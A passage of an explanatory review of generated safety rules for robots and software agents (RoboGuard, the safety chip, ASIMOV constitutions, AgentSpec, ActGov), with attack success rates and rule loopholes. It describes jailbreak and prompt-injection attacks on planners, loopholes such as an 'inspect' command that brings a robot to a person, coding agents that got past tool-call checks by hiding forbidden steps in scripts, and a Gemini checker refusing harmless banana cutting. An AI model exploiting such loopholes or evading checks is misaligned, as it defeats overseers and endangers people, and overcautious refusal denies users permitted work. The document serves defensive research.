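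| The same, with both visible | – | 5.2 |

Shielding the generator seems to work. Even an attacker who could read every formula succeeded only about 5% of the time, because the attacker couldn't change the formulas and had to find a harmful plan that they allowed.

The robot also completed all of its safe tasks, with and without RoboGuard. Each setting had ten, such as counting chairs or finding a place to sit, and none required the robot to approach a person. In the logs included in the paper, the generator barred the robot from entering any region with a person in it and from inspecting anyone. Those formulas would keep the robot from going to somebody who had called it for help, so a score of 100 percent on these tasks is weak evidence that the formulas aren't too restrictive. Designers can avoid the problem by changing the broad rules. With two rules written for disaster response, the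 robot still completed its safe tasks, which included triaging casualties, while the success rate of the automated attack fell from 97.5 to 2.5 percent.

On a real robot, the automated attack succeeded with all 35 harmful requests when RoboGuard was off and with none when it was on. If RoboGuard's true failure rate were 2.3 percent, as in the simulated trials, 35 requests would still produce no failures about 44 percent of the time, so this result doesn't show that RoboGuard is more reliable outside simulation. Ravichandran and colleagues also say they were able to create harder scenes in simulation.

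Another experiment, limited to maps of an office building, measured how much the step-by-step reasoning helps. The attack succeeded in 4.3 percent of trials with reasoning and in 12.8 percent when GPT-4o had to write the formulas straight away. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4o's word choices made no difference when the model reasoned first, but raised the attack's success rate to 25.7 percent when it did not.

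The remaining failures came from the generator, which left out formulas or wrote the wrong ones. It had trouble with rules about the order or timing of events and with objects whose danger depends on their use. In some trials, for example, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. GPT-4o doesn't always make that connection, though it does in both of the attack logs in the paper's appendix, where it forbids the robot to inspect a hammer.

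### What the theorem leaves open

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always returns a safe plan, whatever the planner proposes, where "safe" means that the plan satisfies the generated formulas. The proof doesn't establish that the formulas are right, so actual safety is conditional on their correctness, as the paper states. If the generator omitted the person in region 2, the automaton would accept a plan that drives the robot at them, and the theorem would still be true.

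A formula can also be present but too weak. In one log, the generator explained that the robot should not block a doorway and must leave immediately if it goes there. It then wrote:

G(goto(doorway_1) → F ¬goto(doorway_1))

F sets no deadline, so the formula doesn't require the robot to leave the doorway immediately, and it may not require the robot to leave at all. If goto(doorway_1) is true only during the step in which the robot drives there, any other command later in the plan satisfies the formula, including one to answer a question while the robot is parked in the doorway.

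Commands can have effects that their names don't reveal. In a second log, a person stood on a pavement and the generator wrote a formula that forbade driving there. The robot's "inspect" command first drives it to the region beside the object. A bench stood on the same pavement, and none of the printed formulas forbade inspecting it. Unless the software infers the drive involved in each inspection, a plan to inspect the bench would bring the robot to the person without breaking a rule. Coding agents got past checks on their tool calls in a similar way, by putting a forbidden step inside a script.

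The formulas also depend on the map. In a trial on the real robot, a user asked it to find and collide with a person while its map was still empty. RoboGuard generated no constraints, because the map had no objects for them to refer to, and let the robot explore. When the sensors added a person to the map, the generator wrote a formula that kept the robot away. Regenerating the rules as the map grows is a strength of the design, but the rules can't protect a person the sensors miss. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map as a requirement. They also concede that LTL may not suit cases in which safety depends on how a machine moves, where a barrier function would be more natural.

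A later independent test was much less favourable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested RoboGuard in a household simulator with a GPT-4o planner, 300 unsafe instructions and five kinds of attack. On average, harm occurred in 47.7 percent of episodes without a guardrail and 23.9 percent with RoboGuard. RoboGuard intervened in only 18 percent of episodes, which can lower the harm rate by at most 18 points, so something else, perhaps ordinary variation between runs, must explain the rest of the almost 24-point drop. EMBGuard, a model trained to judge safety directly, without formulas, reduced the harm rate to 19.6 percent when it read the agent's plans.

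The two tests probably differ so much because they involve different dangers. The seven behaviours in the original test correspond closely to the three broad rules: secret watching to privacy, collisions to physical harm, and restricted zones to hazardous areas. The household test included fires, electric shocks and poisoning, which often come from a combination of ordinary objects. A generator has to predict each combination before it can write a formula to prevent it.

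Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, make a related criticism of hand-written constraints, which catch only what somebody thought to check. Their system, SafeGate, has a language model list the hazards of a request before planning begins, then matches each hazard to a template written in advance by people. If a hazard has no template, SafeGate stops until a person supplies one. This brings some omissions to the user's attention, but it interrupts the user and can't help with a hazard that the model never lists.

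### An earlier design in which people state every rule

In the "safety chip" of Yang and colleagues, a predecessor of RoboGuard, a person writes each rule in English and names the objects it concerns. GPT-4 translates the rules into LTL, and an expert checks the formulas. An automaton then tracks the robot's actions one at a time. When the planner proposes a forbidden action, the automaton blocks it, a language model explains which rule the action would break, and the planner tries again from that point. The robot therefore keeps the permitted part of its plan, which RoboGuard's algorithm would discard.

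One task was to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules, some of them deliberately arbitrary, such as turning on the coffee machine before picking up the book. The planner needed four corrections before it finished. One rule allowed the robot to visit the hallway at most three times. LTL has no operator for counting, so this short English rule needs a long formula that spells out four separate visits, one nested inside another, and forbids the whole pattern.

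Yang and colleagues compared this design with putting the rules in the planner's prompt. They used 20 simulated household tasks with up to five rules each. One set of rules covered only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other also covered actions on objects, such as closing the fridge after opening it.

| Arrangement | Runs that broke no rule, room rules | Runs that broke no rule, object rules | Tasks completed, room rules | Tasks completed, object rules |
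|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner not told the rules | 38 | 30 | 90 | 94 |
| Rules in the prompt | 56 | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety chip, formulas unchecked | 84 | 94 | 76 | 88 |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |

The perfect safety score, like the zero violations that Brunke and colleagues reported, is mainly evidence that the enforcer works, because the researchers counted violations against the formulas it was enforcing. The third row is better evidence about the generator. Mistranslated formulas let some violations through and also stopped the robot from finishing tasks it could have done safely. Expert checking removed both problems, provided the experts noticed every mistake.

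Putting the rules in the prompt worked worst when there were many. On a real four-legged robot, the planner broke at least one rule in every run once it had more than five, while the safety chip with checked formulas had no violations. The tests used GPT-4 in 2023, and current models can surely keep track of more rules, though an automaton tracks all of them.

GPT-4 had a simpler task in the safety chip than GPT-4o has in RoboGuard. It only translated rules written by a person, who decided what was dangerous. But that person has to write new rules for every new room, whereas RoboGuard's designer writes three rules once and GPT-4o works out how they apply to each map. This saves the designer work but makes omissions more likely, because GPT-4o could translate perfectly and still overlook a hazard such as the hammer.

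### How accurately models translate

Published accuracy figures for translating English into linear temporal logic range from under 10 percent to 97 percent, depending on the model and, even more, on the test. The most recent come from Schön and colleagues, who counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to a reference formula. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.0 percent of 678 instructions for a robot that visits places and moves objects, and on 97.2 percent of 599 commands for a mine rover. GPT-6 Astra scored 88.5 and 96.2 percent on the same two tests. On a third test, with more deeply nested formulas, the two models scored only 74.0 and 73.3 percent, respectively.

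In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) studied how a formula's complexity affects translation accuracy. They generated formulas at random, turned them into English with fixed templates, and had other models paraphrase the results, which gave 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 67.7 percent correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 62.8 percent. Accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Some apparent mistakes were faults in the test. People reviewed the sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote 29.3 percent of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 9 points.

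These formulas used abstract placeholders, such as "prop_1". When Bayat and colleagues replaced the placeholders with coloured regions on a robot's map, Opus 4.7 was right only 48.4 percent of the time. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) had already reported a severe drop in accuracy when a translator must also ground the formula in a particular world. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 percent on Schön and colleagues' third test, which was drawn from the coloured-region sentences, although they selected the sentences differently than Bayat and colleagues did and may have used a more helpful prompt.

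Bayat and colleagues then gave the correct translations that their software supported to a program that builds robot controllers. The program built controllers for 97.3 percent of them, and every controller satisfied its formula. Most failures happened earlier, since more than half of the instructions never reached the program correctly translated.

Older models did far worse on at least one test. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), GPT-4o was right in 8.3 percent of cases without examples in its prompt and in 14.7 percent with five. The paper's own system produced well-formed formulas 93.7 percent of the time but captured the intended meaning only 27.8 percent of the time, so a check for valid syntax would have missed most of its errors. GPT-4o's low score may not carry over to RoboGuard, because nearly all the formulas in RoboGuard's printed logs have the form "never do this", which is about as simple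 as LTL gets. But the score may help explain why RoboGuard's generator got some rules about timing wrong.

A robot without a network connection can't call a frontier model. Schön and colleagues tried 20 small models, with up to 9 billion parameters, that could run on a laptop. The best scores on the three tests were 57.5, 33.7 and 38.0 percent, in the order given above. They then trained a much smaller classifier that writes no text. For the first two tests, it answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether there is a place to avoid and which one, and a program inserts the answers into formula templates. This method scored 80.0 and 95.4 percent and took about a second per instruction on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The resulting formulas are always well-formed, but they can express only the kinds of rule that the designers listed.

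None of these tests focused on safety rules, which often permit something with exceptions. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) included rules of this kind among 15 requirements from real software documents. On the first attempt, GPT 5.2 was right 83 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 75 percent. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Models often wrote a formula for the caller or for the listeners, but not both.

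The hardest requirement allowed a manual override of an automatic setting except under two special conditions, called e and h here. GPT-5 mini wrote:

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Under this formula, the override is permitted (p) at the next moment whenever the automatic setting is active (a) and neither e nor h holds. The formula looks right but omits the prohibition that was the point of the exception. It does not restrict the override when e or h holds, so a system that always permitted the override would satisfy it. Four of the six models that Newcomb and Ochoa tested got this requirement wrong in all five attempts.

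## Constitutions generated from images and injury reports

A rule such as "be careful with people's belongings" is too vague for an automaton to check, so it has to stay in ordinary language, and a model has to interpret it. For most of the history of robotics, no such model existed. Sermanet and colleagues recount that in 2009, roboticists said they had not built Isaac Asimov's laws into their machines because the laws "are in English".

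In March 2025, Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for generating constitutions from images. Many of these constitutions are much longer than AutoRT's hand-written one. The method builds on techniques for language models in which a model writes good and bad answers to a set of questions and then condenses the difference into rules.

### From an ordinary scene to a rule

The process starts with frames from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices, recorded by mobile robots and people with head-mounted cameras. The frames show nothing dangerous. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model that takes both images and text, proposes an edit to each frame that would make the scene hazardous. For example, it proposed adding a chainsaw to a table that held a bowl of fruit. Imagen 3, an image generator, then produces the new picture. This gives the researchers dangerous scenes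 without the risk of staging them around a real robot.

Gemini next writes several contexts for the edited picture, each with neutral, desirable and undesirable instructions. If the robot is a butler clearing the table, for example, an undesirable instruction is to swing the chainsaw around, and a desirable one is to put it in a drawer. In the same answer, Gemini writes rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions. One rule for this picture was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another was to keep the robot's workspace clear and organised, which could have come from almost any picture. Much of the text in the finished constitutions is similarly vague.

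Thousands of rules written in this way repeat and sometimes contradict each other, so a model merges them one at a time. It rejects any candidate rule that has ethical problems, compares the rest with the rules already in the constitution, and keeps only the more important of any two that overlap. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. For one constitution of 128 rules, the model rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems, and accepted about 6 percent.

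The model compares rules only in pairs, so some repetition remains. In one merged constitution of 32 rules, at least four require the robot to follow established instructions or protocols, but the constitution contains none of those protocols.

### Amending a rule with cases that break it

A model can then amend each rule in rounds. In each round, it invents a situation in which obeying the rule leads to a bad result, then rewrites the rule to cover that situation. It stops when it finds no more such situations or reaches a set number of rounds. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being. A robot surgeon that obeyed it strictly might refuse to perform a life-saving operation, because surgery involves cutting the patient. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

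Sermanet and colleagues tested how far amendment could improve a rule by starting with one that gives almost no guidance: "Do what you think you should do as yourself in this situation." After ten rounds it had grown from 63 characters to 535. Under the new version, the robot must consider immediate and long-term consequences in light of its duties, and if duties conflict, choose the action that balances them best. It must also aim for the least harmful outcome for everyone affected, including non-human life, and accept that some harm may be unavoidable. This is clearly better than the original, but it still doesn't mention any object or action. Sermanet and colleagues saw the same pattern in other rules, and report that rules tend to become general and wordy after ten rounds.

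The researchers generated robot constitutions from images and used hospital injury reports only for testing, although the paper presents both as sources of rules.

### How the researchers scored a constitution

The tests form the ASIMOV benchmark. Some of its questions concern edited pictures like the one with the chainsaw, and others are ethical dilemmas, many based on science fiction. The injury questions are based on reports that a national system collects from the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. Gemini turned the 2023 reports into situations such as a man slicing carrots on a mandoline, with the instruction to forget about the guard.

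For each question, a judging model receives the constitution, the situation and the instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. Sermanet and colleagues treat a violation as a verdict of "undesirable". The score is the percentage of verdicts that match those of human labellers, and random guessing would score about 50%. A model without a constitution is asked directly whether the instruction is undesirable.

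Every constitution also gets a score in "adversary mode", where the prompt tells the judging model to classify good as bad and bad as good while still strictly following the constitution. This is meant to measure how much guidance the text itself contains. For example, inverted values change how a model interprets "do what is best for humanity" but not how it interprets a rule against leaving a fenced area.

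The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge. Scores are percentages, and the last column is the average of the two modes.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (different question) | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Three Laws, ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
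| Act as a good person would, one round | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 | 75.1 |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| The same 32, five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 128 rules from images | 12,520 | 85.6 | 63.4 | 74.5 |
| The same 128, one round | 25,856 | 80.6 | 64.4 | 72.5 |
| The same 128, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The paper's headline figure is the 84.3 percent in the last row, about 26 points above the average for no constitution. Roughly 24 of those points come from adversary mode. In normal mode, which is closer to how anyone would run a robot, the best generated constitution scores only 4 points higher than no constitution (87.7 versus 83.6 percent).

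Even that lead may come partly from the wording of the question. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that asking whether an instruction is undesirable is vaguer than asking whether it violates a text, which puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. A constitution that read only "Do no harm" scored 86.3 percent in normal mode, and one with two rules about acting as a good person would, amended once, scored higher than the longest constitution. The researchers suggest that high scores for short constitutions may reflect the underlying model more than the constitution.

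The constitutions do score differently in adversary mode, but in that mode the model is told both to invert its values and to follow the constitution. An attacker who had taken control of a robot's model would be unlikely to include the second instruction. A high score is therefore good evidence that a constitution is explicit, but much weaker evidence that it would restrain a compromised model.

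### When amendment makes a constitution worse

Five rounds of amendment raised the average for the 32-rule constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, with gains in both modes. The average for Asimov's Three Laws fell from 75.1 to 69.7 percent after one round and was 67.7 percent after ten.

Most of the fall occurred in adversary mode, where the Three Laws dropped from 65.1 to 54.0 percent. One likely reason is that the original First Law is a flat prohibition, which a model can apply whatever its values are. To "minimise harm", the model must weigh outcomes using the values that the prompt has just inverted.

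Results from a separate set of questions based on science fiction fit this explanation. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani found that a single round of amendment raised the Three Laws' score from 91.0 to 95.8 percent in normal mode, the best normal score in their study, but lowered it from 70.9 to 45.0 percent in adversary mode. Averaging the two scores would hide that the amended laws worked better for a well-behaved model but much worse for a compromised one.

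The generated constitutions gained the most on average, 3.7 points, after two rounds of automatic amendment. Some got worse, and the researchers conclude that automatically amended rules need to be tested.

Merging also has a mixed record. Sermanet and colleagues credit it with producing the best constitutions, and the top-scoring constitutions were merged. But before any amendment, 128 rules from images chosen at random averaged 77.9 percent, while 128 merged rules averaged 74.5 percent.

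### A constitution as long as a novel

Ten rounds of amendment made the best constitution about 24 times longer. It has roughly 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel, and more than 2,300 characters per rule. A robot would have to process the whole text each time it checked an action, and a human reviewer would have to read it. Sermanet and colleagues call the length potentially prohibitive. They prefer a constitution of 32 rules derived from science fiction, which averaged 82.3 percent with 12,545 characters.

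A model can misapply a sensible rule. In a live demonstration, Gemini joined a video call and checked instructions against a generated constitution. It allowed the user to cut a banana with a knife but objected when a hand lay on the chopping board instead, citing a rule against harming living things. At another point it refused to let the user cut the banana because a different rule protected fragile items. It also refused to let the user cut an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense, but they treat the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

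In the banana example, the rule about fragile items was reasonable, but Gemini interpreted it too broadly. Other rules are too broad as written. One generated rule forbade the robot to touch door handles without adult supervision, which would confine most robots to a single room. The researchers note that some healthcare facilities might want this restriction, and they use the example to argue against a universal constitution.

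### How much of the evidence comes from one model

Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed the hazards, wrote the rules and most of the test questions, and judged most of the results. The outside check consists of 1,140 human labels, of which 789 concern images, 163 injuries and 188 dilemmas. These labels can reveal a bad judgement about a scene that Gemini proposed, but not a hazard it never proposed, because that hazard would be missing from both the rules and the image questions and so wouldn't affect the score.

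The injury questions are a better test because they are based on real accidents. A six-rule constitution generated from images raised Gemini's score on them from 89.7 to 94.7 percent. It also raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was not used to write it, from 90.6 to 93.2 percent. This is the paper's most encouraging evidence that generated rules carry over to new dangers and new models, but it is thin. With 163 labels, the gains amount to about eight answers for Gemini and four for GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers also evaluated 339 constitutions, so chance probably contributed to the top scores.

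It is also unclear from the scores how much the images contributed. Sermanet and colleagues expect rules grounded in real scenes to cover rare dangers better than rules written in the abstract. Yet 704 rules that Gemini wrote directly averaged 79.6 percent, slightly more than the 128 randomly chosen rules from images, though the list was much longer. And 128 rules based on Gemini's memory of 824 science-fiction works and books about AI reached 83.6 percent after ten rounds, less than a point behind the best constitution from images. The benchmark's dilemmas include questions from the same science fiction, which may have raised their score.

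Another experiment used seven commands that a jailbroken driving model had produced, such as hitting a pedestrian or driving off a bridge. A second model checked each command before it reached the car. With a generated constitution of 24 rules, amended twice, Gemini caught all seven. It did the same with no constitution, as long as the prompt told it to reason first and reminded it that the situation was real. With a constitution of 12 rules, the checker caught all seven before amendment but only five after ten rounds of amendment. Every command was dangerous, so a checker that refused everything would also have caught all seven.

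### Why write the rules down at all

Sermanet and colleagues respond to the objection that, if Gemini has enough common sense to write the rules, a robot could consult Gemini about each action instead. Models differ in what they know, so a shared constitution gives them a common standard, much as laws do for people. Small models that are fast enough to run on a robot may lack the safety knowledge of a large one. People can also read a constitution, check a decision against a particular rule, and change the rules to suit a workplace. For example, a factory might require robots to stop whenever a person is near, but that rule would make a robot useless in a hospital.

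The argument about small models is plausible, but the experiments don't test it, because Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo were both large models when the paper appeared. The case for readable rules is stronger and doesn't depend on the benchmark. The researchers say that robots would need common governing principles even if a constitution didn't improve the scores. But readability favors short constitutions, and the method's best-scoring constitution was 300,000 characters of heavily qualified prose, which nobody can easily inspect or edit. Sermanet and colleagues describe all their constitutions as research material that people must review before using it on a robot.

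### Later versions of the benchmark

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, September 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, with new questions about text, images and video. A Gemini model still wrote the scenarios, but a critic model checked many of them, and five people answered each text and video question. The researchers discarded questions on which people disagreed too much.

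GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 recognised the likely type of injury in 92.3 percent of written scenarios on average. They were less reliable at judging how an action would change the risk, which the best model got right 74 percent of the time. They were also less accurate on video than on text, with GPT-5 dropping 40 points and Opus 4.1 dropping 27.

The part of ASIMOV-2.0 most relevant to constitutions tests whether a model can apply a rule it already has. Each of 164 images comes with a rule about the robot's body or task, such as a 20-kilogram limit on what it may lift, and the model must point to the objects it can safely handle. Pointing to even one forbidden object counts as a violation. The major models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They had the most trouble with rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper. Even a correct constitution could therefore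 fail often, because the model applying it has to judge from a picture how heavy or slippery an object is.

More time to reason generally helped, especially for smaller models, but training helped more. Jindal and colleagues trained Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model for robots, on 200 examples to list every object in the picture, mark each one as allowed or forbidden, and only then point. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of all the models they tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

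In one example, the rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the picture showed a climbing rope with a smoking, glowing section. The original model correctly identified the hot section but misread the request as asking for objects that broke the rule, so it pointed the robot at that section. The trained model marked the rope as forbidden and pointed to other objects, including the metal clips. The improvement could be smaller in a real kitchen, because the training examples came from the same process as the test questions.

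Google had already trained its reasoning models on ASIMOV-type questions, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025), its report on an earlier generation of robot models. Those models' high scores on similar questions are therefore partly a result of that training.

The models Jindal and colleagues tested are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reported significant gains in following safety instructions and in a test of how the model responds to people nearby. A new version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out at the same time. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it tests whether a robot's reasoning model refuses an unsafe command from the model that controls the robot's movements, and whether it reports an impossible task or asks a person for help. These tasks are closer to an enforcer's job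 than answering questions about a still image.

### Principles for language models

Since Constitutional AI, with its hand-written principles, other projects have derived principles from data or had models draft parts of the material.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) compares two ways of deriving a constitution. The older one, ICAI, infers principles from people's choices between pairs of answers. The new one, GCAI, also draws on the reasons people give and on their general values. Survey participants overwhelmingly preferred the GCAI constitution. Models aligned to the two constitutions had similar benchmark scores, though the GCAI model's answers emphasised ethics, safety and non-discrimination more. This result suggests that people's approval of a constitution, while valuable in itself, is a poor guide to how much the constitution will change a model's measured behaviour.

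Models can also turn a constitution's broad principles into criteria for grading answers, the step between the constitution and training. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), generative AI built and refined a grading rubric from a constitution. It also wrote the questions and candidate answers, scored the answers and helped evaluate the resulting behaviour. The researchers reviewed the AI-assisted writing and code by hand. As with the ASIMOV benchmark, the value of such a process depends heavily on where someone other than the model checks it.

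A constrained model has to follow its principles no matter who writes them, including principles that were not included in its training. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive at the time of use, without any human-labelled data. In head-to-head comparisons on principles held back from training, the five trained models won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of the time against models that had the principles in their system prompt, and 66.8 to 86.9 percent of the time against models with explicit instructions to reflect on them. The improvement extended to medical and financial principles, which were very different from the training material. These win rates show that training works better than prompting, but a model could win nearly every comparison and still regularly break some of its principles.

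## Rules for software agents written before deployment

A software agent acts through tool calls, each with a name, such as "transfer", and arguments, such as an amount and a recipient. An ordinary program can therefore check many rules about the agent's actions, without a model interpreting them the way Gemini interpreted its constitutions. Developers can write the rules once, test them and leave them fixed while the agent works. The systems that do this differ mainly in how much of each rule a model writes and in what checks the rule before it takes effect.

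### A rule about sending money

Wang and colleagues illustrate AgentSpec, their rule language, with an agent that can make payments. A user asks it to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and receives money regularly, so the transfer is harmless, but one day the user may also have a colleague called Bob. The rule reads:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
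end
```

This rule triggers just before a transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the enforcer prompts the user whenever the recipient is not a family member. A response can also run a fixed action or have a language model reconsider its plan. Evaluating the conditions takes under 3 milliseconds on average.

These five lines call "is_to_family_member", a Python function that somebody still has to write. Writing it is the hard part, because it must determine which Bob the agent means. A model that writes AgentSpec rules also writes these functions, and several of the mistakes that Wang and colleagues describe were in the functions.

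### Hand-written rules and o1's rules

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for a code-running agent, a household robot, and the self-driving system Apollo. They then had OpenAI's o1 write rules for the same agents. o1 received a description of each agent and its tools, along with three example rules. For the code agent and the robot, it also received a tenth of the risky cases as examples, and the researchers tested its rules on the rest.

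| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code agent | Flagged 333 of 364 risky programs (91 percent) | Caught 87.26 percent of 675 unseen risky cases |
| Household robot | Let through no hazardous task in any of ten categories | Caught 95.56 percent of 225 unseen risky cases |
| Self-driving system | Prevented law-breaking in all 8 scenarios | Prevented law-breaking in 5 of 8 scenarios |

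The two columns are only roughly comparable. For the code agent, the hand-written figure counts programs the agent tried to run and excludes two categories whose programs lacked the flaw the instructions asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless. The hand-written rules lowered the robot's success rate on safe tasks only slightly, from 58.62 to 54.26 percent.

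People still decided what o1's rules should cover. For the code agent, o1 worked from the dataset's descriptions of each risk. For the robot, it used ten guidelines the researchers wrote, such as not putting things that cannot be heated on a stove burner, and for driving it used traffic laws. The experiment therefore mostly tests how well a model translates the guidance it is given into rules, as with the safety chip, not whether it can identify dangers itself.

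Some of o1's rules were too narrow. When the risk was deleting critical configuration files, o1 tended to treat only the files and folders named in its prompt as sensitive, so the agent could delete similar unlisted files. A rule about misplacing lit candles didn't check whether the robot was picking up a lit candle, and a rule about the stove didn't cover a kettle full of wine. In fog or rain, the car had to stay under 30 km/h, but o1 applied the limit only in the fast lane. The other two driving failures involved traffic lights.

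Other rules were too broad. o1 turned a guideline against pouring liquids with unsafe results into a rule that banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. The researchers' own rule compares the target with a list of things that may get wet, so it allows pouring water on a plant but not on a laptop. That rule covered 96 of the 250 risky cases. Wang and colleagues partly blame the guideline's vague wording, which seems fair, though a person reading it would probably have realized that watering plants is safe.

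A rule could also pass the test but still be crude. To prevent collisions, o1 wrote a rule that makes the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle comes within five metres. The hand-written rule adjusts the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Both rules count as successes, even though sudden stops can also cause accidents.

### What the recall figure can mean

The paper labels its household result inconsistently. One table gives 95.56 percent as the share of unseen risky cases in which a rule intervened, which fits 215 of 225 cases. This share is usually called recall, but the abstract calls it precision and gives a separate recall of 70.96 percent. If the abstract's labels were correct, the rules would miss almost a third of risky cases.

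That can't be true of the same 225 cases, because the rules missed only about 10 of them. Also, no whole number of cases out of 225 comes to 70.96 percent. Wang and colleagues say they calculated this figure because the dataset also has safe versions of the risky tasks. But testing a rule on safe tasks can only show whether it forbids too much, not whether it misses a danger.

The 70.96 percent figure does fit the ordinary definition of precision if the rules stepped in 303 times and were right 215 times. The other 88 interventions would then have blocked harmless tasks. Wang and colleagues don't publish these counts, and they attribute the figure partly to missed hazards such as the candle and the wine, so this reconstruction could be wrong. If it is right, o1's household rules had the opposite weakness to the one the labels suggest, because they caught nearly every danger but often blocked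 harmless tasks, as the ban on pouring would.

### Searching for a counterexample

Nothing checked o1's rules before the test. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a solver and a human administrator check the rules a model proposes before the agent has to obey them. ActGov is designed to stop prompt injection through the emails, web pages and other data the agent reads, and it treats the user's own request as trusted.

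GPT-5.5 proposes the rules from descriptions of the tools, records of harmless tasks with the tool calls that completed them, and records of attacks, including attacks that got past earlier rules. Its instructions let it use harmless tasks to justify permissions, but attacks only to justify restrictions. It may not write a rule for one particular test case. After each round, it is shown where the rules failed and proposes a small repair. The main experiment used ten rounds, and the researchers adjusted the repair prompts as they went.

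The finished policy has three layers. The first limits the agent to the tools that the user's task needs. The second prohibits some actions in every task, such as sending data to an address taken from planted text. The third covers doubtful cases, such as a recipient that the agent's model made up, and can require the user's approval.

None of these rules refers directly to the text of an email or a web page. They refer to a fixed list of facts, each with a limited set of possible values, such as whether a tool sends data outside or where an argument came from. This makes it possible for Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to cover every combination of facts. For each safety assertion that somebody has stated in advance, Z3 tries to solve:

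∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ P(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

The sign ∃ means "there exists", r is a set of facts about one tool call, and v is the decision to allow or deny that call. Domain(r) means every fact in r has a legal value, P(r, v) means the rules produce decision v from those facts, and A(r, v) means the decision satisfies the assertion. The query tests whether any possible tool call leads the rules to a decision that breaks the assertion.

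Suppose the assertion is that the agent must never pay into an account whose number came from planted text, and the draft rules check only whether the task involves payments. Z3 would return a counterexample in which the task involves payments, the account number came from planted text, and the decision is "allow". GPT-5.5 would then add the missing condition. When Z3 finds no counterexample to any assertion, the draft goes to an administrator for confirmation, and the rules do not change after that.

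The search is exhaustive only for the assertions on the list, much as RoboGuard's theorem holds only relative to its formulas.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo covers tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. AgentDyn has more open-ended tasks, in which the agent often has to use a legitimate address or instruction from outside content while ignoring a malicious one in the same place. All figures are percentages.

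| Benchmark and agent model | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Harmless tasks completed, ActGov | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7 | 66.7 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0 | 61.7 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7 | 60.0 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7 | 43.3 | 11.1 | 0.7 |
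| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7 | 71.4 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7 | 73.5 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8 | 75.5 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 61.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but agents without it already resisted about nine in ten or more. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, successful attacks fell from 24 to 2 out of 280, while completed harmless tasks fell from 46 to 36 out of 60. That trade is better the more harm a successful attack would do, and it is probably worth making for an agent with access to a bank account.

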